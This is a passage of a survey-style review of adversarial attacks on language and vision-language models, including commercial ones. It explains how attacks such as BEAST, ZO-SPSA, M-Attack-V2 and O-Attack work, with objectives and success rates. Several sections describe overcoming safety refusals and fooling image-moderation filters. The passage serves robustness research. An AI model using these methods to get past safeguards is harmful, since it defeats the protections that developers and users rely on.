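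One of the attacks, BEAST, is a black-box attack that uses scores to build a 25-token ending one token at a time. At each step it extends each of its seven best endings in seven ways, scores the 49 results and keeps the best seven, so a full run takes about 1,200 queries. Howe and colleagues also used GCG, a white-box attack, and a baseline that tries random tokens.

The effect of model size on robustness depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest on less than 20% of texts. On spam detection, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were also more robust on some tasks, but not on spam detection. BEAST gave similar results on both model families.

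Robustness did rise steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 chat models, which had been through safety training. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from each training example, as they found when they trained classifiers on adversarial texts. However, *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested safety refusals in seven models from different families and found that parameter count did not predict the attack success rate.

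Word-substitution attacks give similarly mixed results. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), larger OPT models were harder to fool, but T5 models showed no steady trend with size, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama was slightly more robust than the 13-billion one. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) compared BERT with Gemma models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The Gemma models were generally more accurate at spotting unreliable text, but BERT was the most robust on every task except one.

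In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) compared model sizes within the Llama-3.2 and Qwen2 families. They always attacked the larger model, so their design cannot show whether the smaller one would have been easier to fool. In a separate test on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, replacing words generally reduced accuracy on exam questions more than misspelling words did.

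### Asking the victim to compare two images

An attacker can again make small pixel changes to the input of a vision-language model, but the model's description of the image may stay the same through hundreds of them. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* avoids this problem by asking the victim model which of two images is closer to the attacker's goal.

Asking for a confidence score is simpler but works badly. The researchers ran Square Attack, the random search with coloured squares, on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model whose true scores they could read. At each step they also prompted the model for its confidence that the picture contained a dog. The stated confidence was mostly 0, 5 or 95. If the true confidence falls from 93% to 91% and the output is 95 both times, the attacker cannot tell that the change helped.

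The attacker can avoid this rounding by showing the model both images and asking which is less likely to contain a dog. The answer gives the direction of the change without a numerical score. This is enough for Square Attack, which uses scores only to decide whether to keep the latest square. The attacker keeps the square if the model picks the image that contains it, and uses a separate yes-or-no question about the object to test whether the attack has succeeded.

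The researchers checked the comparisons against the true scores. When the model wrongly chose the new image, the two scores were close, so accepting it did little harm. The more common error was rejecting a better image, which wastes a query but leaves the search where it was.

The paper describes this as using the model's introspection, but the model's answers may partly reflect what is visible in the images. In one published run on a picture of a fish, the model chose the new image because a purple square covered the middle. The attack works either way, but a comparison based on visible obstruction is weak evidence that the model can report its internal confidence.

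### Results on ten models

The experiment used 57 ImageNet images that every victim model recognised before the attack. The attacker had 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 32/255, twice the usual limit in transfer studies. The researchers used three CLIP models to create adversarial images for the transfer attack, then used the same images as starting points for the comparison attack.

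The table shows untargeted success rates, in which each image accounts for about 1.75 percentage points. The last column is a baseline in which the attacker reads the model's log-probabilities (the logarithms of its token probabilities) and uses no transfer. Dashes mark models that do not provide log-probabilities.

| Victim model | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons | Log-probabilities |
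|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | – |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | – |
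| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | – |

Transfer alone beat comparisons alone on nine of the ten models. The gap was 24 images on GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's image encoder closely resembles the CLIP surrogates, but they could not inspect it. The exception was Claude Haiku 3.5, which comparisons fooled on 26 images and transfer on 20. That six-image gap in a sample of 57 could easily be due to chance.

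Combining the methods helped most where transfer was weak. On Claude Opus 4, comparisons raised the number of successful images from 18 to 37, while on GPT-4o mini they added only one. A transferred image that fails may still have moved close to the victim's decision boundary, which would give the search a better starting point.

The results of targeted attacks differed more between models. Without log-probabilities, these attacks failed on every Qwen and Llama model, because the models could not reliably judge which image was more likely to contain the target object but not the original one. On GPT-5 mini, adding comparisons raised targeted success from 70.1% to 79.0%. In the test, the model has to answer whether the picture contains the target object and not the original one, which is easier to pass than having to name the target object unprompted.

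The same comparison method also works on text. With at most 200 queries per request, it overcame safety refusals in at least 98% of cases on five of six language models and in 40% of cases on the sixth. However, the attacks started from prompts that researchers had already tuned to each model.

### Whether capable models are easier to attack

The paper concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack. The Qwen results support this, with success rising from 5.3% to 47.4% as the models get larger. The smallest Qwen model always chose the first image, even after the researchers swapped the two, so its answers contained no useful information. The results for the two Llama models differ by only one image.

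The commercial models do not follow the pattern. GPT-5 mini was harder to fool than the older GPT-4o mini, and Claude Haiku 3.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, was the easiest to fool. These models also differ in training and image processing, so the figures don't establish the opposite trend either.

The log-probability results help explain the trend within Qwen. When the attacker could read the probabilities, success was 96.5% on the 7B model and 82.5% on the 72B model. The larger model was harder to fool when the attacker had an accurate score, but it leaked more information through its answers because it gave the attacker better comparisons.

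Even this explanation does not fit Llama-3.2-90B. The attack using comparisons fooled it on 28.1% of images and the attack using log-probabilities on only 10.5%, although log-probabilities should contain at least as much information as a comparison. The log-probability attack may have been poorly suited to this model, or the comparisons may have favoured visible squares that barely changed the model's probabilities.

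The attack also works only if the model answers the queries. GPT-4o mini consistently refused to compare prompts designed to overcome safety refusals, which left the attacker with no signal. Developers could train models to refuse such comparisons more often, but the models might then refuse harmless ones too. Developers could also look for long runs of nearly identical queries.

### Measuring how far the answer shifts

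An attacker can also get a signal from the victim model's ordinary answers. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces HardPatch, which uses a separate text encoder to measure how similar two answers are. HardPatch divides the image into 49 patches and blanks out each one in turn. It then replaces up to four patches with noise, starting with those whose removal changes the answer most. It tries random variations of the noise and combines those that move the answer in the desired direction.

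A control experiment suggests that the noise does more than hide part of the picture. On LLaVA-1.5, the answer's similarity to a chosen target text was 0.865 when the patches contained optimised noise and 0.463 when they were blank.

The evidence for the attack's efficiency is much weaker. Ai and colleagues report 100 to 300 queries per image, but their stated settings use 200 noise samples per step and 100 steps per patch. Ranking the patches takes another 49 queries, so ranking plus a single step would take about 250 queries, and a full run on four patches would take about 80,000. They also report mostly average similarities rather than success rates. The averages for GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 were 0.759 and 0.772, both below the paper's 0.8 threshold for a successful targeted attack.

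### Why two queries per step can still be expensive

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, use random directions to attack the safety refusals of three open models. They call their method ZO-SPSA and describe it as needing only inputs and outputs. However, the output it reads is not the model's written answer. Its loss is

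L(x) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x, prompt),

where x is the image and each yᵢ is a response that the attacker has chosen in advance. The attacker therefore needs the probability of text that the model may never have written. An ordinary chatbot doesn't return this, so the attack relies on a rich form of score feedback.

At each step, the attacker draws one random vector Δ and estimates the i-th entry of the gradient as

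ĝᵢ = [L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ)] / (2hΔᵢ),

where h is a small constant. This takes two loss evaluations, however many values the image has. Guan and colleagues call the estimate "dimension-free", but that describes only the cost of one step.

The attack uses only the sign of each ĝᵢ. Dividing by Δᵢ gives the same sign as multiplying by it, so the update depends on the signs of the random vector and on which of the two losses is larger. The attacker therefore learns from two evaluations only whether to move along a random pattern of signs or against it. For a 224 by 224 image whose gradient entries all have the same size, a single step gets about 50.1% of the signs right, compared with 50% by chance. This advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image, so larger images generally require more steps.

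ZO-SPSA took 50,000 iterations, compared with 5,000 for a white-box attack on the same models. Each ZO-SPSA iteration evaluates the loss twice, for a total of 100,000 evaluations, although the paper elsewhere gives the budget as 50,000 forward passes. On InstructBLIP, ZO-SPSA used 29 gigabytes of memory, compared with 38 for the white-box attack, because it did not have to compute gradients, but it took 22 hours instead of 3.

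When the perturbation had no limit, Guan and colleagues judged the attack successful on 60% to 83% of the harmful requests in their test, depending on the model. However, the loss fluctuated throughout, and more steps did not reliably help. In a sensitivity test with a smaller h, apparently on MiniGPT-4, 54.0% of answers were toxic after 10,000 iterations, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000. The unaltered image produced 34.8% toxic answers, so stopping at 30,000 would have left almost no effect. An attacker would have to test the image repeatedly during the run to know when to stop, which adds queries.

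## Transfer tests on commercial multimodal models

An attacker can avoid repeatedly querying a commercial model by using open encoders to build the image and sending the model only the finished version. Most such attacks match embeddings, the vectors an image encoder produces. The attacker picks a source image, such as an ostrich, and a target image, such as people riding an elephant. They then change the source slightly until the open encoders give it an embedding close to the target's. If the commercial model's encoder maps images similarly, the model describes people riding an elephant.

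### The cosine objective

Let f be an open image encoder, x the source image and z the target image. The attacker chooses δ to maximise

cos(f(x + δ), f(z)) = f(x + δ)·f(z) / (‖f(x + δ)‖ ‖f(z)‖), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The objective doesn't involve a language model or a prompt, so the attacker doesn't need the victim model's weights or the question a user will ask about the image.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach as AttackVLM and compared two kinds of target: the vector of a sentence and the vector of an image generated from that sentence by a text-to-image model. On a CLIP encoder with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, unaltered images had an average similarity of 0.14 to their target sentences, and the generated images had 0.31. Matching the sentence directly raised the similarity of the altered images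 to 0.57, while matching the generated image raised it to 0.30. Since 0.57 is almost twice the score of images that actually depict the sentence, the perturbations that match the sentence directly are probably exploiting quirks of that encoder.

Transfer results support this reading. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions with a budget of 8/255. Image matching made the open model LLaVA describe the target on 61.0% of images, compared with 27.6% for sentence matching. Most later attacks therefore match images. AttackVLM could also use text feedback from queries to refine its images, but its tests covered only open models.

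*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, not the AttackVLM team) describes how later work built on AttackVLM. *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a commercial chatbot, adding random frequency changes and an ensemble of surrogate models combined by the Common Weakness attack (CWA). *Omni-Attack* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) focused on open-ended questions about an image. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, matched random crops of the two images instead of whole images, and reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4o and other models of the time.

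Two attacks extend M-Attack's objective. FOA-Attack also matches the vectors of individual patches. MPCAttack adds two surrogates from outside the CLIP family: DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, and a small open vision-language model.

### Why the gradients of cropped images disagree

At each step, M-Attack crops a random part of the altered image and a random part of the target, then moves the first crop's vector towards the second's. The crops should work like the random transformations in other transfer attacks, which average out effects specific to the surrogate model. Averaging helps only if the gradients from different crops partly agree, so Zhao, Li and their colleagues measured how similar those gradients are.

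They first kept the target crop fixed and compared gradients from two crops of the source over the pixels both crops contained. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the total area the crops covered. When both the source and target crops changed, as they do in M-Attack, the cosine similarity between successive gradients was close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the patch grid. A vision transformer's patches have fixed positions, so shifting a crop by a few pixels slightly changes the pixels in every token and also changes the attention weights. The gradient is also concentrated in narrow spikes, so even an unchanged pattern barely overlaps with itself after a small shift. ResNet-50, which slides its filters across the image, gave similar gradients for crops that overlapped heavily.

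Their attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of K crops at each step. As with an ensemble, this keeps the part μ that the gradients share and shrinks the rest. If the rest is independent noise with mean squared length σ² per crop, the expected cosine between two such averages is roughly

‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + σ²/K).

If single-crop gradients have a cosine of 0.02, then σ² is 49 times ‖μ‖², and averaging ten crops raises the cosine to 1/(1 + 4.9) ≈ 0.17. Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.2 for the full attack, which uses ten crops. By the same formula, 100 crops would give 0.67 but require ten times as much computation.

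Cropping the target causes a different problem. A crop of a street scene might contain only sky, and the attack would then spend a step making the source look like sky. M-Attack-V2 changes the target only mildly at each step. For variety, it adds P auxiliary images, which it retrieves from a public photo collection because CLIP places them near the target. With cₖ for the k-th crop and aₚ for the p-th auxiliary image, the attack maximises

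(1/K) Σₖ [cos(f(cₖ(x + δ)), f(z)) + (λ/P) Σₚ cos(f(cₖ(x + δ)), f(aₚ))],

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the auxiliary images.

Zhao and colleagues prove upper limits on how far heavy cropping can move the target's vector and how far the retrieved auxiliary images can lie from it. The second limit is lower if those images are close enough to the target. These limits don't show which method causes more drift in practice, so tests that remove parts of the attack are better evidence. Removing the averaging over crops lowered success from 58% to 44% on GPT-6 Luna and from 68% to 57% on GPT-6 Astra. Also removing the auxiliary images lowered it to 32% on Luna and 49% on Astra. Removing momentum lowered success by 12 points on Luna but raised it by two on Astra.

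### Choosing surrogates by patch size

Because the gradients depend on the patch grid, Zhao and colleagues suspected that an attack would transfer poorly between encoders with different patch sizes. They attacked three earlier commercial models using pairs of surrogates with the same patch size. The last row shows their final ensemble, which contains four CLIP encoders.

| Surrogates | Patch size in pixels | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
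|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DINOv2 encoders | 14 | 91% | 5% | 81% |
| Two large CLIP encoders | 14 | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 16 | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders | 32 | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Final ensemble | 14, 16 and 32 | 99% | 67% | 97% |

Claude 3.7 looks robust against three of the four pairs and vulnerable to the fourth. A researcher who tried only surrogates with small patches could have concluded that the model resisted transfer attacks. The table does not show that Claude 3.7 itself uses 32-pixel patches, because only one pair has the larger patches and the encoders also differ in size and training data.

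Zhao and colleagues chose the final ensemble partly based on these results, after comparing several mixtures of surrogates on the same three commercial models. Choosing surrogates this way uses information from queries, even if constructing each image requires no queries. This does not affect their tests on newer models, which they did not use to choose the ensemble.

### Results on current commercial models

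The main test used 100 pairs of source and target images with ε = 16/255. A judge model scored from 0 to 1 how closely each victim model's description matched the target, and a score above 0.3 counted as success. SSA-CWA is the attack from the Bard study. The last two rows use surrogates from outside the CLIP family as well.

| Attack | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
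|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best surrogate | 2% | 2% | 5% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| SSA-CWA | 17% | 10% | 26% | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| M-Attack | 85% | 88% | 95% | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| FOA-Attack | 87% | 92% | 97% | 44% | 22% | 45% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 97% | 95% | 98% | 60% | 76% | 61% |
| MPCAttack | 98% | 100% | 100% | 48% | 49% | 38% |
| M-Attack-V2, extra surrogates | 99% | 99% | 99% | 73% | 83% | 75% |

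The plain cosine objective with a single encoder almost never works on these models. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its lead over MPCAttack on the GPT-6 models does not come from its choice of surrogates. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with MPCAttack's surrogates, it still led by 24 to 32 points on the three GPT-6 models and was within one point of MPCAttack on the other three models.

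Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on every image when tested on GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, so GPT-6 Astra appears much more resistant. A different judge scored the GPT-5 answers, but the share of descriptions containing at least half of the target's keywords also fell, from 79% on GPT-5 to 50% on GPT-6 Astra. Claude models became easier to fool, going from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Sonnet 5.5. The developers have not published enough detail about their encoders for outsiders to explain either change.

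### Smaller perturbations and preprocessing

In the next test, M-Attack-V2 succeeded less often on all five models as the perturbation budget shrank, with the steepest drop on Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results come from a separate run, so the 16/255 row differs from the one in the previous table.

| Budget | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
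| 4/255 | 20% | 57% | 13% | 19% | 20% |
| 8/255 | 69% | 98% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| 16/255 | 94% | 100% | 68% | 58% | 64% |

At 4/255, no attack in the comparison exceeded a 20% success rate on a GPT-6 model. An attacker who wants a high success rate has to use a larger perturbation, which people can sometimes see. Zhao and colleagues asked participants to sort 50 images, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, into altered and clean. At 16/255, participants spotted 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they spotted 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. The participants knew some images were altered, so ordinary users would probably notice fewer.

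Commercial services often compress or resize images before a model receives them. Zhao and colleagues tested JPEG compression and purification, in which a diffusion model adds noise to the image and then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation. The table shows M-Attack-V2's success on earlier models.

| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
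| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Strong purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Compression gave little protection. Strong purification stopped nearly all attacks, but it comes close to redrawing the image, and the experiment does not measure how much useful detail it removes from clean images. The experiment also used only the standard attack. An adaptive attacker could include the purifier in the optimisation, so the last row is an optimistic estimate of the protection.

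### Where the surrogate and the victim look

Embedding matching assumes that the surrogate and the victim depend on the same parts of an image. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this by finding the most important 20% of patches for LLaVA and for two CLIP encoders. For each encoder, they divided the number of patches in both its selection and LLaVA's by the number in either, and got 0.11. Two random selections of 20% would share 4% of the patches and cover 36% between them, which also gives 0.11. The agreement was no better than chance, even though LLaVA's own encoder belongs to the CLIP family.

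Regions that CLIP linked to a written description of the image agreed better with LLaVA, at 0.22. The attack therefore concentrates its changes in those regions and is designed to make the victim model describe the image wrongly in any way. With three CLIP surrogates and random transformations, it succeeded on 80.0% of images on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. An untargeted version of the Bard study's attack reached 45.7%, 36.9% and 53.3% with the same surrogates and transformations.

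Zhang and colleagues give the budget as 8/255, but their formula fixes only the average limit across the image. If the relevant region filled a tenth of the image and received an even share, each of its pixels could change by about 66/255. Some of the advantage over attacks that stay within 8/255 everywhere may therefore come from larger changes where they matter most. Even so, the older attack's 53.3% on GPT-5.4 shows that it is much easier to make a model describe an image wrongly than to make it give a chosen description.

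### Matching several late layers

The attacks so far mostly compare the final output of each surrogate. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, argue that this ties the perturbation too closely to one encoder. They compared layers with centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs relative to one another. It equals 1 if the arrangements differ only in rotation and scale.

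They used 1,000 captioned photographs to examine the last five layers of two CLIP models and two open vision-language models. Neighbouring late layers often had similarity values above 0.9. Several pairs of late image and text layers agreed at least as well as the final pair. Some surrogate layers before the last also resembled the victim's layers more closely than the final ones did.

Their attack, O-Attack, works in three stages.

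1. Select a block of late layers in each surrogate. Use the surrogate's own final projection to convert their outputs into vectors that the attack can compare with those of the target image and its captions.
2. At each step, crop the images at random and switch off random parts of the surrogates. The maximum share switched off grows during the attack.
3. Score every combination of surrogate and crop, then change the image to raise the mean score and lower the variance.

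The score for the target image is the cosine similarity described earlier, averaged over the chosen layers. A second score rewards similarity to captions of the target and penalises similarity to captions of the source. For each score, the attack maximises m − λv, where m and v are the mean and variance across the surrogate models and λ is a weight. The variance is subtracted because a success that depends on one surrogate is less likely to transfer to other models. For example, surrogate scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of about 0.11. With λ = 1, the result is about 0.39, which is lower than the 0.5 for an image that scores 0.5 on all three.

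The theory behind this preference assumes that the victim's score is an average over the surrogate conditions with different weights. Under that assumption, the score is at least m − √(κv), where κ measures how far the weights depart from the original ones. For m = 0.6, v = 0.04 and κ = 1, the score is at least 0.4. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that similar layers do not establish that a real victim meets this assumption.

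The attack was tested on 24 models with 1,000 image pairs and a budget of 16/255, and a judge score above 0.5 counted as success. The table gives results for four of the models and the averages for both groups.

| Victim model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
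| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok | 37.6% | 50.1% | 79.6% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Mean of ten "commercial" models | 36.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 64.6% | 77.1% |
| Mean of 14 other models | 49.1% | 54.0% | 69.6% | 71.5% | 81.7% |

The label "commercial" is loose. By the paper's own description, the ten models include open-weight ones such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, and some of the others are the cheaper versions in their families. Including them does not inflate O-Attack's average, since its mean on the four models in the table is 81%, higher than its mean on all ten. The lowest rate among the 24 was 49.2%, on Seed 2.0 Lite.

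O-Attack used the same three CLIP surrogates as M-Attack and FOA-Attack, so its lead over them must come from the method. With only one surrogate, it reached an average of 60.0% on six models. Changing the schedule for switching off parts of the surrogates reduced the average on those six models from 81.4% to between 73% and 76%, so an attacker who could not tune the schedule might do slightly worse.

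At 8/255, the average on the same six models was 47.7%, ranging from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5. M-Attack-V2 averaged 33.2% and MPCAttack 34.3%. All the individual rates at this budget are whole percentages, which suggests they come from about 100 images instead of 1,000.

### Other questions and longer reasoning

Nie and colleagues tested whether images altered to change a model's caption also impair its ability to answer specific questions, using 300 images and questions from a standard test of visual question answering. O-Attack reduced average accuracy across six models from 60.7% to 16.1%, even though the attack did not use the questions when altering the images. In a test of image moderation, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of unsafe images before O-Attack altered them and 9.1% afterward, while Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

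More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort, a difference too small to show that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.8 became steadily more robust across five effort levels. On GPT-5, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of images at low, medium and high effort.

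The likely reason is that the reasoning starts from the encoder's output. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 identified a suspicious area and zoomed in on it, but its final answer still followed the target image. These attacks change how a model interprets an image. Researchers have had far less success with transferable images that override a model's safety refusals.

### What counts as a success

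The rates for M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack are based on different score thresholds. Under the judging instructions published by Nie and colleagues, scores of 0.3 to 0.5 are for descriptions that share a general theme but are not very similar, and scores of 0.5 to 0.7 are for descriptions of the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. A threshold of 0.3 can therefore count an answer that is only loosely related to the target. The 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 do not show that the newer model is easier to fool, or that M-Attack-V2 is the stronger attack.

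Many answers fall near these thresholds because they mix the two images. In one of O-Attack's examples, the source is a motorboat and the target is sheep in a field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described sheep looking out of a red truck with a boat on top. The attack inserted the sheep but failed to remove the vehicle. Whether that failure matters depends on the attacker's goal, since the description would fool a filter that searches for sheep but would make a human reader suspicious.

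A second measure is the share of the target's keywords that appear in the model's description. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of M-Attack-V2's images contained at least a quarter of the keywords for 69% of images, at least half for 50% and all for 20%. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 99%, 88% and 48%. The loosest threshold also counts accidental matches. AttackVLM's images passed it 13% to 14% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, while the judge counted at most 2% of them as successes.

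The two papers' results for AnyAttack, which trains a network to generate perturbations, differ by more than their thresholds can explain. Zhao and colleagues found that it succeeded on 49% of images on Grok 4.7, while Nie and colleagues found that it succeeded on only 1.5% on an earlier Grok model. The average judge score in the second test was 0.054. Since scores cannot be negative, at most 0.054/0.3 = 18% of the scores could exceed 0.3, so lowering the threshold to 0.3 could not have raised the result to 49%. The model version, the images or the way each team ran the attack must account for the rest of the difference.

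### How precise the rates are

With 100 independent image pairs, a 60% success rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 70%. For the 97% success rate on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the interval is about 92% to 99%. With 1,000 pairs, the interval around 60% would be only three points either way.

M-Attack-V2's success rates vary between its own tables, even under what appear to be the same settings. On GPT-6 Astra, the rate is 60% in the main comparison, 68% in the tests of components and budgets, and 69% in the test of step sizes. On GPT-6 Luna, the corresponding rates are 76%, 58% and 72%. The 18-point range on Luna is larger than chance would usually produce between two sets of 100 images.

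Results can vary from run to run because the attack picks its crops at random, the commercial models sample their answers, and a provider can update a model between runs. If all the runs used the same images, the usual confidence interval does not describe this variation. Rankings of close competitors are therefore uncertain, and so are small effects such as the two-point gain on Astra from removing momentum.

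Zhao and colleagues also tested 1,000 pairs on five of the six commercial models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of images on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% on GPT-6 Luna, 97% on Grok 4.7 and 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash. M-Attack's success rate on Astra fell from 40% with 100 pairs to 28% with 1,000. M-Attack-V2 still outperformed M-Attack, but 53% is a better estimate of its success rate on Astra than the 60% in the paper's abstract.

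### Reruns by other teams

The tests by Nie and colleagues are also an outside check on M-Attack-V2. With 1,000 pairs and the stricter threshold, M-Attack-V2 averaged 65.5% on their ten models and clearly beat M-Attack on all of them. They measured its running time at about 283 seconds per image on one graphics card. Zhao and colleagues report 24 seconds on the same type of card, but for a version with two crops per step, while their main results use ten. O-Attack took about 245 seconds. None of these comparisons includes a rerun of O-Attack by an outside team.

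SGHA-Attack succeeded much less often in tests by Zhao and colleagues than in those by Wang and colleagues. The attack builds several reference images of the target and matches intermediate layers as well as the final one. Using 100 image pairs and a budget of 16/255, Wang and colleagues reported success on 79% of images on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 and 26% on Claude 3.5. Zhao and colleagues ran the official objective, averaged over three CLIP encoders, at the same budget, and it succeeded on 1% to 4% of images on the six current commercial models.

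Besides using different victim models, the rerun differed from the original in at least two ways. Wang and colleagues had not released their generated reference images, so Zhao and colleagues used the official fallback, which takes the target image itself as the reference. The original tests on commercial models also combined SGHA-Attack with M-Attack's framework, including its crops. Zhao and colleagues do not mention doing this.

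The lack of crops could plausibly explain SGHA-Attack's weak transfer. It did about as well as AttackVLM, which doesn't use crops either, while M-Attack, which does, reached 24% to 95% on the same models. O-Attack also matches intermediate layers, but it combines this with random crops and transfers well. Rerunning SGHA-Attack with M-Attack's crops and the original reference images would show whether its method still works on current models or whether its earlier success depended on older models.

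## Experiments in which image attacks failed to transfer

Image jailbreaks make a model comply with harmful requests it should refuse, whereas the images in the previous section make a commercial model describe the wrong picture. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to transfer these jailbreaks among more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they built themselves, and found little or no transfer between most of the models.

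These failures were unexpected because jailbreak text had transferred between language models and altered images had transferred between classifiers. However, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) had already given examples in which transfer does not occur, even though it found that two classifiers share a significant part of the space of perturbations that fool them.

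### One image for many requests

Each image was universal, so it had to work with many different harmful requests. It had no perturbation budget, so every pixel could take any value. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer by how harmful it was and how much it would help someone with a harmful aim. Schaeffer and colleagues' percentages are these ratings rescaled to 0–100%, not success rates.

The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was optimised on, typically within 500 steps, but none worked on other models, even those with the same image encoder or the same language model. It made no difference whether the language model had been through safety training.

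Adding surrogates usually improves transfer between classifiers, so the researchers also built one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even for requests it had not been optimised on, but it did not work on any model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks fail to transfer because there are too many possible images. A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ options, while a 512 by 512 colour image has about 10^1,900,000. The search can then find an image that works on each of eight models without exploiting anything they share. This can't be the full explanation, because a 224 by 224 image with a perturbation budget of 16/255 still has up to about 10^229,000 versions, and such images often transfer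 between classifiers.

### Transfer between nearly identical models

The exceptions were transfers between nearly identical models. Four of these models started with the same weights in the image encoder, the language model and the connector between them, and differed only in the amount of training data. An image built using the model with the least data produced a score of 87.5% on that model and raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

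The attack weakened as the model was trained further. An image built using a model that had made one pass through its training data worked best on versions saved shortly afterwards. Once the model had made three passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

No image attack transferred from a model trained in one stage to one trained in two, although both started from the same weights. One-stage training adjusts the connector and the language model together, while two-stage training first adjusts the connector alone, so its second stage starts with a different connector than one-stage training does. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer depends critically on how image information enters the language model.

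In a final test, the researchers attacked one, two or eight surrogate models closely related to each victim model. Transfer improved with each increase, and with eight surrogates the scores came close to the maximum for every victim except the two-stage model, which still resisted. Larger ensembles therefore help, but in these experiments the surrogates had to resemble the victim closely.

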